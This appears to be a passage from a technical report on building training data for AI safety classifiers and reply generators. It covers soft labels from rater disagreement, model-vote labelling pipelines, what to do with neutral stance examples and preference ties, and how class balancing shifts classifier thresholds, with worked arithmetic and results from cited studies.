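| Own class | Controversial | The operator will treat disputed content differently | The class mixes unrelated kinds of dispute |

Majority vote is the usual choice, but it can remove real differences between groups of raters as well as noise. For most of the demographic groups in DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found conversations that the group considered unsafe but the overall majority considered safe. A guard model trained on the majority's labels cannot learn that those groups object.

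If a team drops disputed examples from its test set as well as its training data, scores rise because the test has become easier. The guard model's erratic handling of borderline messages then shows up only in use.

These choices matter most for a guard model, because a generator's loss can't represent a 60/40 split between raters. The team could multiply the generator's loss on the milk reply by 0.6, but this would only make the generator imitate the reply less strongly.

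### Training on the raters' split

For any number of classes, the soft-label loss on one example is

L = −Σ p(c) log q(c)

where p(c) is the share of raters who chose class c, and q(c) is the probability the model gives it. Take two guard models that judge the milk reply. One gives "safe" a probability of 95% and the other gives it 60%. With the gold label "safe", the confident model has a loss of 0.05 and the hesitant one 0.51, so training favours confidence. With the soft label, the order reverses:

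- confident model: −0.6 log 0.95 − 0.4 log 0.05 = 1.23
- hesitant model: −0.6 log 0.60 − 0.4 log 0.40 = 0.67

No model can get a loss below 0.67 on this example, because the raters' disagreement contributes that much. The confident model's loss is 0.56 above this minimum, and that difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its probabilities and the raters' votes.

A guard model whose scores matched the split among raters would give the operator the share of informed people who would object to a message. The operator could then block, for example, any message that more than 30% of people would call unsafe.

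Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of label on three datasets. ChaosNLI has 100 votes per pair of sentences on whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The other two contain texts rated for politeness by about seven people each and hard-to-classify photos with 50 votes each. The researchers trained a small classifier on top of a fixed pretrained model and repeated each final run with ten random seeds.

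Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two datasets. KL divergence fell on all three. The paper's abstract reports an average reduction of 32%, but the reductions in its results table are 32% for the photos, 16% for politeness and 13% for ChaosNLI, an average of about 20%. Some reduction was to be expected, because training on soft labels minimises KL divergence.

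A more demanding test is whether the model becomes less certain on the examples that divide people. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the model's uncertainty and the raters' rose from 0.13 to 0.28. This is a clear improvement, but the model's uncertainty still only weakly predicts which examples people dispute.

Singh and colleagues recommend collecting several votes per example for safety and toxicity, but they did not test either. They argue that the spread of votes is the correct target when raters "legitimately disagree", a condition that safety data often doesn't meet. If the four "unsafe" votes on the milk reply came from raters judging the user's message, training on the soft label pushes the guard model to rate a harmless reply as 40% unsafe. One symptom of training on such labels is that the model hedges on clear cases.

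Soft labels are also more precise with more raters. If 60% of all informed people would call a reply safe, the share among five raters will typically be off by about 22 percentage points, compared with about five points for 100 raters. A soft label from five votes is therefore a rough estimate for any single example, though the errors partly average out over a large dataset.

### Rewarding a model for matching the raters

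Some guard models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. To train one by imitation, a developer needs written reasoning for every example, but the raters supplied only votes. Reinforcement learning doesn't require it, because the model writes its own answers and the developer rewards the better ones.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, applied soft labels in this setting. Their model writes a probability for each class, such as 60% and 40%, and the reward depends on how close these are to the raters' votes:

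reward = w × (1 − distance)

The distance is 0 when the model's probabilities match the votes and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The weight w measures how divided the raters were, from 0 for a unanimous vote to 1 for an even split. The baseline model's reward was the probability it gave to the majority label. The table shows results on ChaosNLI and on GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments labelled for emotion.

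| Reward | ChaosNLI distance | ChaosNLI F1 | GoEmotions distance | GoEmotions F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.375 | 0.473 | 0.681 | 0.345 |
| Majority label | 0.477 | 0.650 | 0.542 | 0.591 |
| Match to the votes, without w | 0.192 | 0.686 | 0.449 | 0.544 |
| Match to the votes, with w | 0.181 | 0.758 | 0.465 | 0.589 |

Rewarding the majority label on ChaosNLI improved F1 but left the model further from the raters' votes than before training. Rewarding a match to the votes reduced this distance on both ChaosNLI and GoEmotions, but improved F1 only on ChaosNLI.

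Wu and colleagues credit part of the improvement to the weight, which is supposed to make the model learn more from disputed examples. The arithmetic of their training algorithm makes this doubtful. The algorithm samples four answers to each example, then subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. All four answers concern the same example, so they share the same w, and it cancels:

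(w·r − w·mean) / (w·sd) = (r − mean) / sd

The algorithm adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so the cancellation isn't quite exact. The main exception is a unanimous example, where w is zero, so every reward is zero and the model learns nothing. In practice, the weight therefore mostly removes unanimous examples from training. Unanimity should be rare among 100 raters, so the weight probably can't explain the rise in F1 from 0.686 to 0.758 on ChaosNLI. Each result comes from a single training run, so luck may account for much of the difference. The reward for matching the votes is the part worth copying, although Wu and colleagues didn't try it on a safety task.

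### Pipelines in which models do the voting

Paying five people to rate each of a million examples is too expensive for most teams, so some now use disagreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, to find the ambiguous examples.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe a guard model from Ant Digital Technologies built this way. They collected 1.9 million examples with existing safety labels and had a large language model, GLM-5.1, label them again. The next step depended on the result:

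1. If the new label matched the original, they kept the example.
2. If it didn't, they ran GLM-5.1 on the example three more times.
3. If the three runs agreed on a new label, an expert checked it. The team kept the confirmed corrections and deleted the rest.
4. If the three runs split two to one, the example went into a class called Borderline.

After balancing, 44,763 of the 811,897 training examples (5.5%) were Borderline. This share does not measure how common ambiguity is, because the team set a target of about 5% in advance.

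The procedure also misses many unstable examples. If GLM-5.1 is equally likely to label a message safe or unsafe, its first label contradicts the original with probability 1/2, and three more runs then split with probability 3/4. Only 3/8 of such messages end up in Borderline, while half keep their original label without further runs.

Liu and colleagues used the class to decide which training examples should include written reasoning. The finished guard model outputs only labels, so the reasoning is used only during training. The table gives average F1 after the first stage of training.

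| Examples trained with written reasoning | Requests | Replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
| All | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| A random half | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| All Borderline examples and half of the rest | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |

Including reasoning in every example hurt performance, probably because the model learned to rely on text that it doesn't produce in use. The Borderline version did best overall, but it beat the version without reasoning by only 0.004 and was slightly worse on requests.

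Its lead over the random half is larger, at 0.020. This is odd, because half of the Borderline examples would have had reasoning in the random version too, so the two versions differ on only about 22,000 examples, under 3% of the data. Each version has only one score, so some of that gain could be luck. Every version also includes the Borderline class, so the experiment can't show whether having the class helps. Testing that would require a version with those examples removed or returned to their original labels.

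The dataset that Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present in *SafeAtlas-VL* has 1.5 million training examples, each an image, a request about an image or a reply to such a request. To label requests and replies, they used Qwen3Guard, which has three labels, and GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4, which output only safe or unsafe. They sorted the 12 possible combinations of labels into five levels. The lowest and highest levels require a unanimous verdict, and every kind of disagreement falls in between. For images alone, they used two general models and discarded any image on which the models disagreed.

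To decide how to label examples on which the judges disagreed, the researchers ran the judges on two existing datasets with safe/unsafe labels and counted how often each combination of verdicts coincided with an unsafe label.

| Level | Requests labelled unsafe | Replies labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe core | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Safe leaning, disputed | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Boundary, uncertain | 55.8% | 48.5% |
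| Unsafe leaning, disputed | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unsafe core | 96.5% | 96.6% |

Human raters mostly confirmed the order of the levels. Three annotators each compared 500 pairs of examples and chose the riskier one or declared a tie. When the two examples were at least two levels apart, the annotators picked the higher-level one 80.2% of the time and the lower-level one 5.8% of the time. For neighbouring levels, the figures were 61.8% and 15.8%.

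The exact levels are much less reliable. In a separate check, five people assigned levels to 600 examples. The dataset's label matched their most common answer for only 52.5% of the examples, though it was within one level for 83.8%. The guard model trained on these labels matched the human answer more often, at 59.8%, and seems to have averaged out some of the judges' errors. Wang and colleagues also report that reviewers found 94.3% of 4,500 items correct, but those reviewers mainly checked whether the images, requests and replies fitted together and suited their harm category.

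### Whether a split between models means real ambiguity

Both pipelines assume that models disagree about an example because it is ambiguous. The steady rise in the SafeAtlas-VL table seems to support this, but the 55.8% rate in the middle could arise in two ways. Each request there might divide informed people roughly 56 to 44, or 56% of the requests might be plainly unsafe and the rest plainly safe, with judges too weak to tell which is which. A middle label suits the first case, but the second calls for better labels. One existing label per example isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

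Studies with several human votes per example give the assumption some support. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares language models with human coders on texts from 14 studies. The models disagreed with one another much more on texts where the human coders also disagreed. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), models and people scored answers to riddles, and people disagreed more often on the answers where the models disagreed.

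The clearest evidence against treating disagreement between raters as a sign that a case is evenly balanced comes from *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026). Two models judged whether AI tutors had been sycophantic, or too ready to go along with a student, and they disagreed on 530 cases. The researchers reviewed every one and decided that 520 were sycophantic. If the cases had been evenly balanced, the verdicts should have been more mixed. It looks more as if one judge in each split was too lenient. However, the researchers reached their verdicts by discussion, which can hide a real difference of opinion, and they describe many of the cases as a grey zone.

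Models can also agree on a wrong label. The same researchers checked 100 cases on which the two judges agreed and overturned ten. The *CulturalRiddles* judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and each rejected at least a quarter of the valid but unexpected answers. A mistake that every judge makes produces no disagreement. In SafeAtlas-VL, 6.6% of the replies that all three judges called safe had an unsafe label in the source data.

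The two pipelines are likely to make different errors. According to *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree*, a safety judge is fairly consistent with itself but often differs from other judges, apparently because each applies its own definition of safety. Running one model several times, as Liu and colleagues did, detects examples on which its answers vary but misses those that would get a different answer under another reasonable policy.

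Using several judges picks up differences in policy, which are a real form of ambiguity, but also differences in ability. Qwen3Guard reads only text, so if a user sends a photo of a bomb and asks "How do I make this?", it has to judge the question without the photo, which the other two judges can see. The resulting split would put the request among the disputed examples, although anyone who saw the photo would find it clear.

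To test whether disagreement between models indicates real ambiguity in its own data, a team could take 100 examples on which its models split and 100 on which they agree, mix them, and have five trained raters label each one without seeing the models' labels. If the raters split on 40 of the first group and ten of the second, the models' splits reflect real ambiguity, and a soft label or a separate class is reasonable. If the raters are nearly unanimous on both groups, the models' splits are errors and the examples need correct labels. If the raters split equally often on both, the models' votes don't indicate ambiguity, and the team will have to pay for human votes.

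## Dropping, merging or keeping neutral examples

When raters agree that a reply is neutral, the team still has to decide what to do with it. A team that wants its model to stop supporting plans like the laxative one could treat the reply "How long has this been going on?" as a good, useless or misleading example.

Two research groups that started from ToxiChat, a Reddit dataset with stance labels, made opposite choices. Baheti and colleagues discarded disagreeing replies and trained a generator towards neutral ones, while Qian and Yan discarded neutral replies and kept the disagreeing ones. Both groups used DialoGPT-medium, a model with only 345 million parameters. Nobody seems to have repeated either experiment on a modern model, so the results may not apply to current systems. The closest later tests concern a similar choice in preference training.

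### Training a generator towards neutral replies

In ToxiChat, 42% of people's replies to offensive comments agreed with them, compared with 13% of replies to safe comments. DialoGPT, which was trained on Reddit, showed the same tendency. Baheti and colleagues wanted to remove it, but 2,000 labelled threads were too few, so they trained classifiers on ToxiChat and used them to label 5 million more Reddit threads. They kept only confident labels, choosing cut-offs so that at least 75% would be right.

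Only about 10,000 replies passed the cut-off for disagreement, and the researchers left them out. Each experiment then used about 250,000 threads. One method fine-tuned DialoGPT only on replies with the wanted labels, such as safe and neutral. The other kept the unwanted replies too and marked every reply with a control label.

The test set had 500 threads that ended in an offensive comment. The table shows how the classifiers labeled the models' replies, with disagreement calculated as the remainder.

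| Training | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond DialoGPT's own | 13.8% | 79.6% | 6.6% | 29.6% |
| Safe replies only | 18.4% | 76.4% | 5.2% | 16.0% |
| Safe and neutral replies only | 9.0% | 86.4% | 4.6% | 18.2% |
| Control label for safe | 22.4% | 72.2% | 5.4% | 29.6% |
| Control labels for safe and neutral | 11.4% | 85.4% | 3.2% | 20.6% |

Training on safe replies alone nearly halved the share of offensive replies but made the model agree with offensive comments more often, probably because inoffensive replies are often friendly and friendly replies tend to agree with the previous comment. Facebook's Blender chatbot, which was trained on polite conversations, agreed even more often, in 24.2% of threads. It tended to open with phrases such as "I know right?"

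With both methods, adding the neutral requirement to the safe requirement roughly halved agreement. Because the drop appeared with both methods, it is less likely to be due to chance.

Human raters saw a smaller benefit. Two people labelled replies to 250 of the test threads, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged that 53 of the original model's replies (21.2%) expressed agreement, compared with 43 (17.2%) from the model trained on safe and neutral replies. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about a quarter of the time. The model with control labels showed no improvement, at 21.6%. Nobody rated the model trained on safe replies alone, so its rise in agreement to 18.4% was measured only by the classifier.

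Baheti and colleagues concluded that their stance classifier counted too many replies as neutral and too few as agreeing. The error also differed between models:

| Model | Neutral, by classifier | Neutral, by human raters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | 61.8% | 59.6% | 2.2 points |
| Original DialoGPT | 79.6% | 71.6% | 8.0 points |
| Trained on safe and neutral replies | 86.4% | 74.4% | 12.0 points |
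| Control labels for safe and neutral | 85.4% | 69.2% | 16.2 points |

Compared with the human ratings, the classifier's scores were most favorable to the two models whose training data it had selected. These models had probably learned to write replies that the classifier labels as neutral, including some that it mislabels. People rated only half of the threads, so part of the difference may be noise. Even so, a team that uses a classifier to select neutral replies shouldn't use the same classifier to measure success.

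A neutral reply can also be offensive or irrelevant. In one thread, users were talking about killing a named woman, and GPT-3 replied that it wouldn't mind watching a shark eat her. The paper labels this reply neutral and offensive. In another, users were insulting a man called Blake, and the model trained on safe and neutral replies answered, "A true epic underdog story." This reply is neutral and harmless but unrelated to the conversation. Raters found 77.2% of that model's replies plausible in context, compared with 65.2% for the original DialoGPT and 91.2% for Blender.

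### Why a merged class teaches so little

Qian and Yan's method allowed only two stances, supportive and non-supportive, so they had to either merge the neutral replies with the disagreeing ones or drop them. Merging worked worse and left the prefixes "confused about the stances". The paper doesn't explain what the confusion looked like, and it gives no numbers for the comparison, so readers can't tell how large the difference was.

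The proportions of stance labels in ToxiChat suggest a likely cause. A team with 4,500 replies in those proportions would have 4,000 neutral, 400 agreeing and 100 disagreeing.

| Choice | Supportive class | Non-supportive class | Disagreement within the non-supportive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 400 agreeing | 4,000 neutral and 100 disagreeing | 2.4% |
| Drop | 400 agreeing | 100 disagreeing | 100% |
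| Keep neutral as a third class | 400 agreeing | 100 disagreeing | 100% |

A generator learns to reproduce the mix of replies under each control label. With the merged class, setting the label to "non-supportive" would produce disagreement about 2.4% of the time. A model trained on all 4,500 replies without labels would disagree 2.2% of the time, so the label would barely increase disagreement.

The merged label excludes agreement, which makes up 8.9% of the full set. But the other 91% of replies look the same with or without the label, so training on it mostly teaches the prefix what ordinary Reddit replies look like. A small prefix trained on a small dataset could easily fail to learn that agreement is excluded.

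Oversampling the smaller class doesn't solve this. If the team repeated the 400 agreeing replies until both classes were the same size, the non-supportive class would still be 98% neutral. Changing the mix inside that class requires the original three labels, so a team that merges classes should keep those labels.

The ratio of 40 neutral labels to one disagreeing label covers every labelled pair of comments in ToxiChat, but Qian and Yan trained only on the replies that chatbots had written, so their proportions may have been less extreme. The effect would be weaker at ten to one, but the merged class would still be 91% neutral.

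Classifiers have a related problem with merged classes. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) explains that ordinary training minimises average error, so a rare group inside a broad class has little effect on the result. The paper constructs cases in which accuracy on the rare group falls towards zero as the group's share shrinks. In the same cases, a training method that uses the finer labels to reduce error on the worst-served group stays close to full accuracy.

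The effect also appears in practice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro, 2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important groups that broad labels had hidden. The causes included rarity, poor labels and features that were hard to see.

### Why the classifier needed the neutral replies

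Qian and Yan's offensive-language classifier did better when its training data included the neutral replies. It didn't predict stance, so the replies' neutral stance was not a source of error. It also had to classify every message users sent, including neutral ones, whereas a prefix can specialise in one kind of reply because the operator decides when to use it.

A simpler explanation for the improvement might be that keeping the neutral replies gave the classifier far more text to learn from, whatever the stance of that text. After oversampling, the classifier had 4,794 training examples, while the prefixes had 1,000. The finished classifier was 78.7% accurate, but the paper doesn't give its accuracy without the neutral replies. Comparing equally large training sets with and without neutral replies would separate the two explanations.

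### What a generator may lose without neutral examples

A generator trained only on agreement and disagreement has no examples of replies that ask a question or add information without taking a side, so it will probably take sides too often. Qian and Yan's results allow a partial test of this, because they scored their models' replies using an outside stance classifier with four classes: support, deny, comment and query. The last two roughly correspond to ToxiChat's neutral label.

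The table gives average scores for replies to offensive messages. The three comparison systems were a single prefix trained on acceptable replies, a pair of prefixes trained to differ from each other, and a classifier that selected which prefixes to apply. All the prefixes were trained on data without neutral replies.

| Model | Support | Deny | Comment or query |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT without a prefix | 0.253 | 0.261 | 0.486 |
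| Single prefix | 0.323 | 0.314 | 0.363 |
| Pair of prefixes | 0.324 | 0.313 | 0.363 |
| Classifier, then prefixes | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.368 |
| Qian and Yan's own method | 0.225 | 0.292 | 0.483 |

In all three comparison systems, the neutral score fell by about a quarter while support and denial both rose, as one would expect of models that have learned always to take a side. The prefixes were supposed to reduce support for offensive messages but increased it, which is bad for safety. The neutral score also fell on inoffensive messages, from 0.512 to between 0.369 and 0.386, so the models had become more opinionated in general.

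However, no system in the comparison kept the neutral replies, so the drop in the neutral score could have another cause. Qian and Yan's own method, in the last row, used the same reduced data but gave the model more information about the user's message, and it kept almost all of the neutral score. Even without the two extra loss terms they designed for it, the method scored 0.453. This suggests that dropping neutral replies may contribute to a generator taking sides but isn't enough to cause it alone.

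The scores also aren't shares of replies. Human raters judged 71.6% of the original DialoGPT's replies neutral in Baheti and colleagues' test, while the outside classifier gave the same model a neutral score of 0.486. The two tests used different threads, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The changes in score between rows are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Later tests with tied preferences

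Many developers now fine-tune generators on preferences instead of labelled replies. A rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Sometimes neither is better, so the pair is a tie. A tie differs from a neutral stance because it compares the quality of two replies, but developers can handle it in the same ways. They can drop the tie, merge it with the wins by naming a narrow winner, or keep it under its own label.

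Dropping neutral examples is common. For Llama 3, Meta's team collected preferences in four grades and trained on only the two strongest. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested dropping, merging and keeping them on a translation model with 7 billion parameters and a summarisation model with 2.8 billion.

They started from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of the winning reply relative to the losing one. For each pair, the loss is

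−log σ(d), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The margin d measures how much more strongly the model favours the winner than it did before training. The loss always falls as d grows, so recording a tie as a narrow win trains the model to favour one of two equally good replies.

The alternative gives ties their own probability. One version that Chen and colleagues tried uses

P(win) = σ(d − α)

P(tie) = (e²ᵅ − 1) × σ(d − α) × σ(−d − α)

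where α sets how readily the model declares a tie. They chose α = log 3, so that two equal replies tie half the time. At a margin of 4, the probability of a tie is only about 5%. Training on a clear pair still increases the margin, but training on a tie now moves it towards zero.

Recording ties as wins made the models worse at translation and summarisation, and dropping the ties worked better. Giving ties their own outcome did about as well as dropping them, and the models changed less from their starting point. Chen and colleagues also checked whether each translation model's margins could tell clear pairs from ties in new data:

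| Training data | Clear pairs identified | Ties identified |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| Ties recorded as wins | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Ties as their own outcome | 74.5% | 71.7% |

The model that had never seen a tie usually showed a strong preference for one of two equally good translations. This resembles the loss of neutral replies in Qian and Yan's prefixes, but this study also tested models that kept the middle examples. The test somewhat favours the model in the last row, because it applies the same formula that model was trained on. The study also didn't involve safety, and it identified ties with automatic scores instead of asking raters. Still, it measures dropping, merging and keeping side by side, which neither stance study does.

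Ties can also help reward models, which score replies for use in later training. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained two small reward models on 32,768 pairs of replies and varied the share of ties, giving each tie a target halfway between a win and a loss. When they raised that share from zero to half, accuracy on data like the training set rose from 93.6% to 95.3% for one model and from 92.2% to 93.4% for the other.

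On a separate benchmark, some proportions of ties gave slightly better results than no ties, and others gave slightly worse results. Training on ties alone failed completely, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all replies the same score. The comparison may understate the value of ties, because the total number of pairs was fixed and each tie replaced a clear preference. A team that already has ties can add them without removing any clear preferences.

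### Neutral pairs that correct a bad habit

A team may even want to create neutral examples. Suppose the safer reply in most training pairs contains more emojis. The model may learn to prefer emojis, and so choose wrongly wherever the pattern reverses. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, proposed adding ties between replies that are equally good but differ in the irrelevant feature. Each reply wins half the time, so the feature stops predicting the winner.

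Some ties are much more useful for training than others, because a tie has nothing to correct if the model already treats the two replies as equal. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore chose the ties on which the model showed the strongest preference. They tested this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with safety data in which they had planted the emoji pattern, and made each tie by pairing a safe reply with a copy that had its emojis removed. When they reversed the pattern at test time, the model picked the safe reply 68.4% of the time after training with 500 selected ties and 59.3% after training with 500 random ones.

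The problem was artificial, and the researchers knew exactly which feature to neutralise. Real neutral replies rarely come in such neat pairs. But the result suggests that a sensible way to choose among thousands of neutral examples is to run the current model on them and keep those for which it wrongly makes a strong prediction either way.

### Splitting the neutral label before dropping it

"Neutral" often covers several kinds of reply, and a team may need to drop only some of them. The stance scheme in *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from social media conversations, divides replies that neither agree nor disagree into five classes:

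- **Elaborates:** the reply adds related information or context.
- **Query:** the reply sincerely asks for clarification, evidence or an explanation.
- **Neutral:** the reply stays on the topic but adds nothing meaningful.
- **Unrelated:** the reply is about something else.
- **NA:** the reply is unintelligible or has several equally reasonable readings.

Under this scheme, "How long has this been going on?" is a query, and the remark about an underdog story is probably unrelated. A generator could learn something useful from the query but not from the remark. The scheme also counts sarcastic and rhetorical questions that signal opposition as disagreement, so it may recover some disagreeing replies that a hurried rater would call neutral.

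ToxiChat's single "N/A" option covered all five, so irrelevant replies in the merged class, as well as its lopsided proportions, could have caused some of the confusion Qian and Yan saw. A team could relabel a few hundred neutral replies to find out how much of its own neutral class is worth keeping.

### A rule for each use of neutral data

Developers who want a model to give neutral replies should train it on neutral examples, and can drop the disagreeing ones if there are too few to learn from. They still need to check the neutral examples for safety and relevance. People should also rate a sample of the trained model's output, because the wrong choice can lead to evasive or irrelevant answers, or to a model that no longer objects to anything.

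A team should first check that its model needs the training. DialoGPT agreed too readily with offensive users, but some current models already move towards moderate positions. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended towards weaker stances during debates, whether their role was to support or oppose the topic, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. In *Hidden Consensus* (2026), models instructed to agree, disagree or be diplomatic sometimes converged on hedged answers to sensitive prompts. Neither study trained the models or tested them mainly on offensive messages, but more neutral examples could make this hedging worse.

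If neutral replies interfere with teaching a model to disagree, it is better to keep them out of the disagreeing class. The simplest way is to drop them. Keeping them under a third control label should also preserve the model's ability to ask a question or add a fact, though neither stance study tried this.

To test whether the label works, the team can generate 200 replies with it and 200 without, and have raters judge them without knowing which are which. If the raters find 60 disagreements in the first set and five in the second, the model has learned to disagree when given the label. If they find eight and five, the class probably still contains many neutral replies. The team should also compare the model's replies to ordinary messages before and after training. A sharp fall in questions and comments in those replies suggests that the model now takes sides when it has no reason to.

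**Neutral text that the model will receive in use should stay in the training data, with the correct label for the task.** Suppose a stance classifier is trained only on agreeing and disagreeing replies, then receives 900 replies, of which 800 are neutral, 80 agree and 20 disagree. It must mislabel every neutral reply, so even if it labels the other 100 correctly, its accuracy is 11%. If it splits the neutral replies evenly, only 80 of the 480 replies it labels "agree" are correct. The same classifier would score 100% on a test set that also lacked neutral replies, so the team would not notice the problem until deployment.

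Generators can also become less safe when their training data leaves out the kinds of input they will later face. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) compared models trained from scratch on different selections of text. Using only the text that its scoring system rated safest raised the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 43.8%, apparently because the model had never learned how to respond to unsafe material. Adding rewritten versions of the unsafe text lowered the rate to about 34%, and adding examples of refusals lowered it to 25.1%. The discarded text included plainly harmful material as well as borderline text, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of dropping neutral examples.

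## Balancing the classes by oversampling and weighting

After choosing which examples to keep, a team has to decide how much each class should count in training. Unsafe replies are usually rare, so a guard model trained on the natural mix may miss many of them. Repeating the unsafe examples, or giving them more weight, makes the model flag more replies. It also changes what the model's scores mean, and a team that overlooks this can end up with a much stricter model than it wanted.

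### How the mix changes a classifier's scores

Suppose a training set has nine safe replies for every unsafe one. It includes 100 replies so alike that the classifier can't tell them apart, of which raters labelled 80 safe and 20 unsafe. The loss is lowest when the classifier gives each of these replies a 20% probability of being unsafe. The team then balances the whole set to 1:1 by repeating every unsafe example so that it appears nine times. The group of 100 now has 80 safe examples and 180 unsafe ones, so the loss is lowest at a probability of 180/260, or about 69%. The classifier therefore flags all of these replies at the usual threshold of 50%.

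The general rule is easiest to see in odds, which are p / (1 − p) for a probability p. By Bayes' rule,

odds(unsafe | reply) = [P(reply | unsafe) / P(reply | safe)] × [P(unsafe) / P(safe)]

Using k copies of each unsafe example leaves the first factor unchanged and multiplies the second by k, which adds log k to the log-odds of every reply. In the example, k is 9, and the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25. Multiplying the loss on unsafe examples by 9 has the same effect.

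| Probability of "unsafe" under the 9:1 mix | After balancing to 1:1 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

Clearly safe and clearly unsafe replies keep their labels. Those between 10% and 50% change from safe to unsafe, so choosing a class balance mostly means deciding how to label borderline examples.

A generator with control labels doesn't have to estimate how common each class is, because the operator chooses the label. Extra copies of the disagreeing replies give the generator more training on the "disagree" label without changing which replies that label should produce. A generator without control labels reproduces the mix of replies in its training data, so extra copies of one kind of reply make that kind more frequent in its output.

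### Moving the threshold back

A team can undo the shift after training. If q is the balanced model's probability, the probability under the original mix is

p = q / (q + k(1 − q))

For q = 69% and k = 9, this gives 20% again. The team can also keep the scores unchanged and move the threshold to k / (k + 1), which is 90% here. Blocking every reply that scores above 90% on the balanced model is the same as blocking every reply that scores above 50% on the original one.

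Some teams will prefer the stricter model. If missing an unsafe reply is c times as bad as blocking a safe one, the best policy is to block whenever the probability of "unsafe" exceeds 1 / (1 + c). For c = 9, this threshold is 10%, which is equivalent to a 50% threshold on a model trained after balancing a dataset with nine safe replies for every unsafe one. Balancing such a dataset and keeping the default threshold therefore amounts to assuming that a missed unsafe reply is nine times as bad as a false alarm. That may be reasonable, but the operator should set this ratio according to their priorities rather than let it depend on how many unsafe examples the team happened to collect.

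The correction needs a score, but many guard models output only "safe" or "unsafe". Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, used the probability that such a model assigned to the first word of its output as the score. They were adapting Meta's Llama Guard 3 to Taiwanese users and tested how the class mix affected the result. They trained one version on 16,267 prompts in their natural proportions, with 7% unsafe. For a balanced version, they kept all 1,168 unsafe prompts and discarded safe ones until the classes were equal. The test set had 133 unsafe and 532 safe prompts. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

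| Training data | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 16,267 prompts | 125 of 133 | 1 of 532 |
| Balanced, 2,336 prompts | 128 of 133 | 5 of 532 |

Balancing increased the weight of the unsafe class 13-fold relative to the safe class, and the model became stricter, as expected from the arithmetic. The change was small, presumably because few test prompts were near the boundary. The differences were only three and four prompts, so chance could also explain much of the result.

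The balanced model was also slightly worse at ranking prompts by risk. The area under its precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.950, compared with 0.970 for the natural mix. Adding a constant to every log-odds can't change the order of the prompts, so the new proportions alone don't explain this drop. Balancing also removed nearly 14,000 safe examples, which the model may have needed. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of class distribution, although Chu and colleagues describe it as doing so.

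Moving the threshold fails in several situations:

- **The model has memorised its training data.** The loss on every example is then close to zero, and multiplying it by nine changes little. The real shift can be much smaller than log k, so the team should measure it on new examples.
- **Real messages differ in kind.** The correction assumes that safe messages in use resemble the safe training examples. A guard model that trained on small talk and now receives chemistry questions may score all of them too high, and no value of k describes that error.
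- **Safe and unsafe scores overlap.** If the model gives the same score to a harmless question and a dangerous one, every threshold gets one of them wrong.

### Class weights and the focal loss

With three classes, each class gets its own weight. The weighted cross-entropy loss on one example is

L = −w(y) × log p(y)

where y is the correct label, p(y) is the probability the model gives it and w(y) is the weight for that class. A common choice makes the weights inversely proportional to the number of examples. ToxiChat, the Reddit dataset with stance labels, has about 40 neutral labels for every four that agree and one that disagrees, so these weights would be 1, 10 and 40.

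Baheti and colleagues trained their stance classifier with a weight of 1 for neutral labels and 100 for agreeing and disagreeing ones. These weights overcorrect the imbalance. The 40 neutral labels keep a total weight of 40, while the four agreeing labels count for 400 and the one disagreeing label for 100. In effect, the classifier trains on data in which 74% of replies agree.

They also tried the class-balanced focal loss, which changes two things at once:

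L = −[(1 − β) / (1 − βⁿ)] × Σ (1 − p(m))^γ × log p(m)

The first part is a class weight, where n is the number of training examples with the correct label. When β is 0, every class has the same weight, and as β approaches 1, the weights approach inverse proportion to n. Values in between treat each additional example of a class as worth slightly less than the one before, on the grounds that it probably repeats something the data already contains. Baheti and colleagues set β to 0.9999. For classes of 5,000, 500 and 125 examples, in roughly ToxiChat's proportions, the calculation is:

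| Label | Examples (n) | 1 − βⁿ | Weight relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5,000 | 0.393 | 1 |
| Agree | 500 | 0.0488 | 8.1 |
| Disagree | 125 | 0.0124 | 31.7 |

The weights are therefore about 1, 8 and 32, a little milder than 1, 10 and 40.

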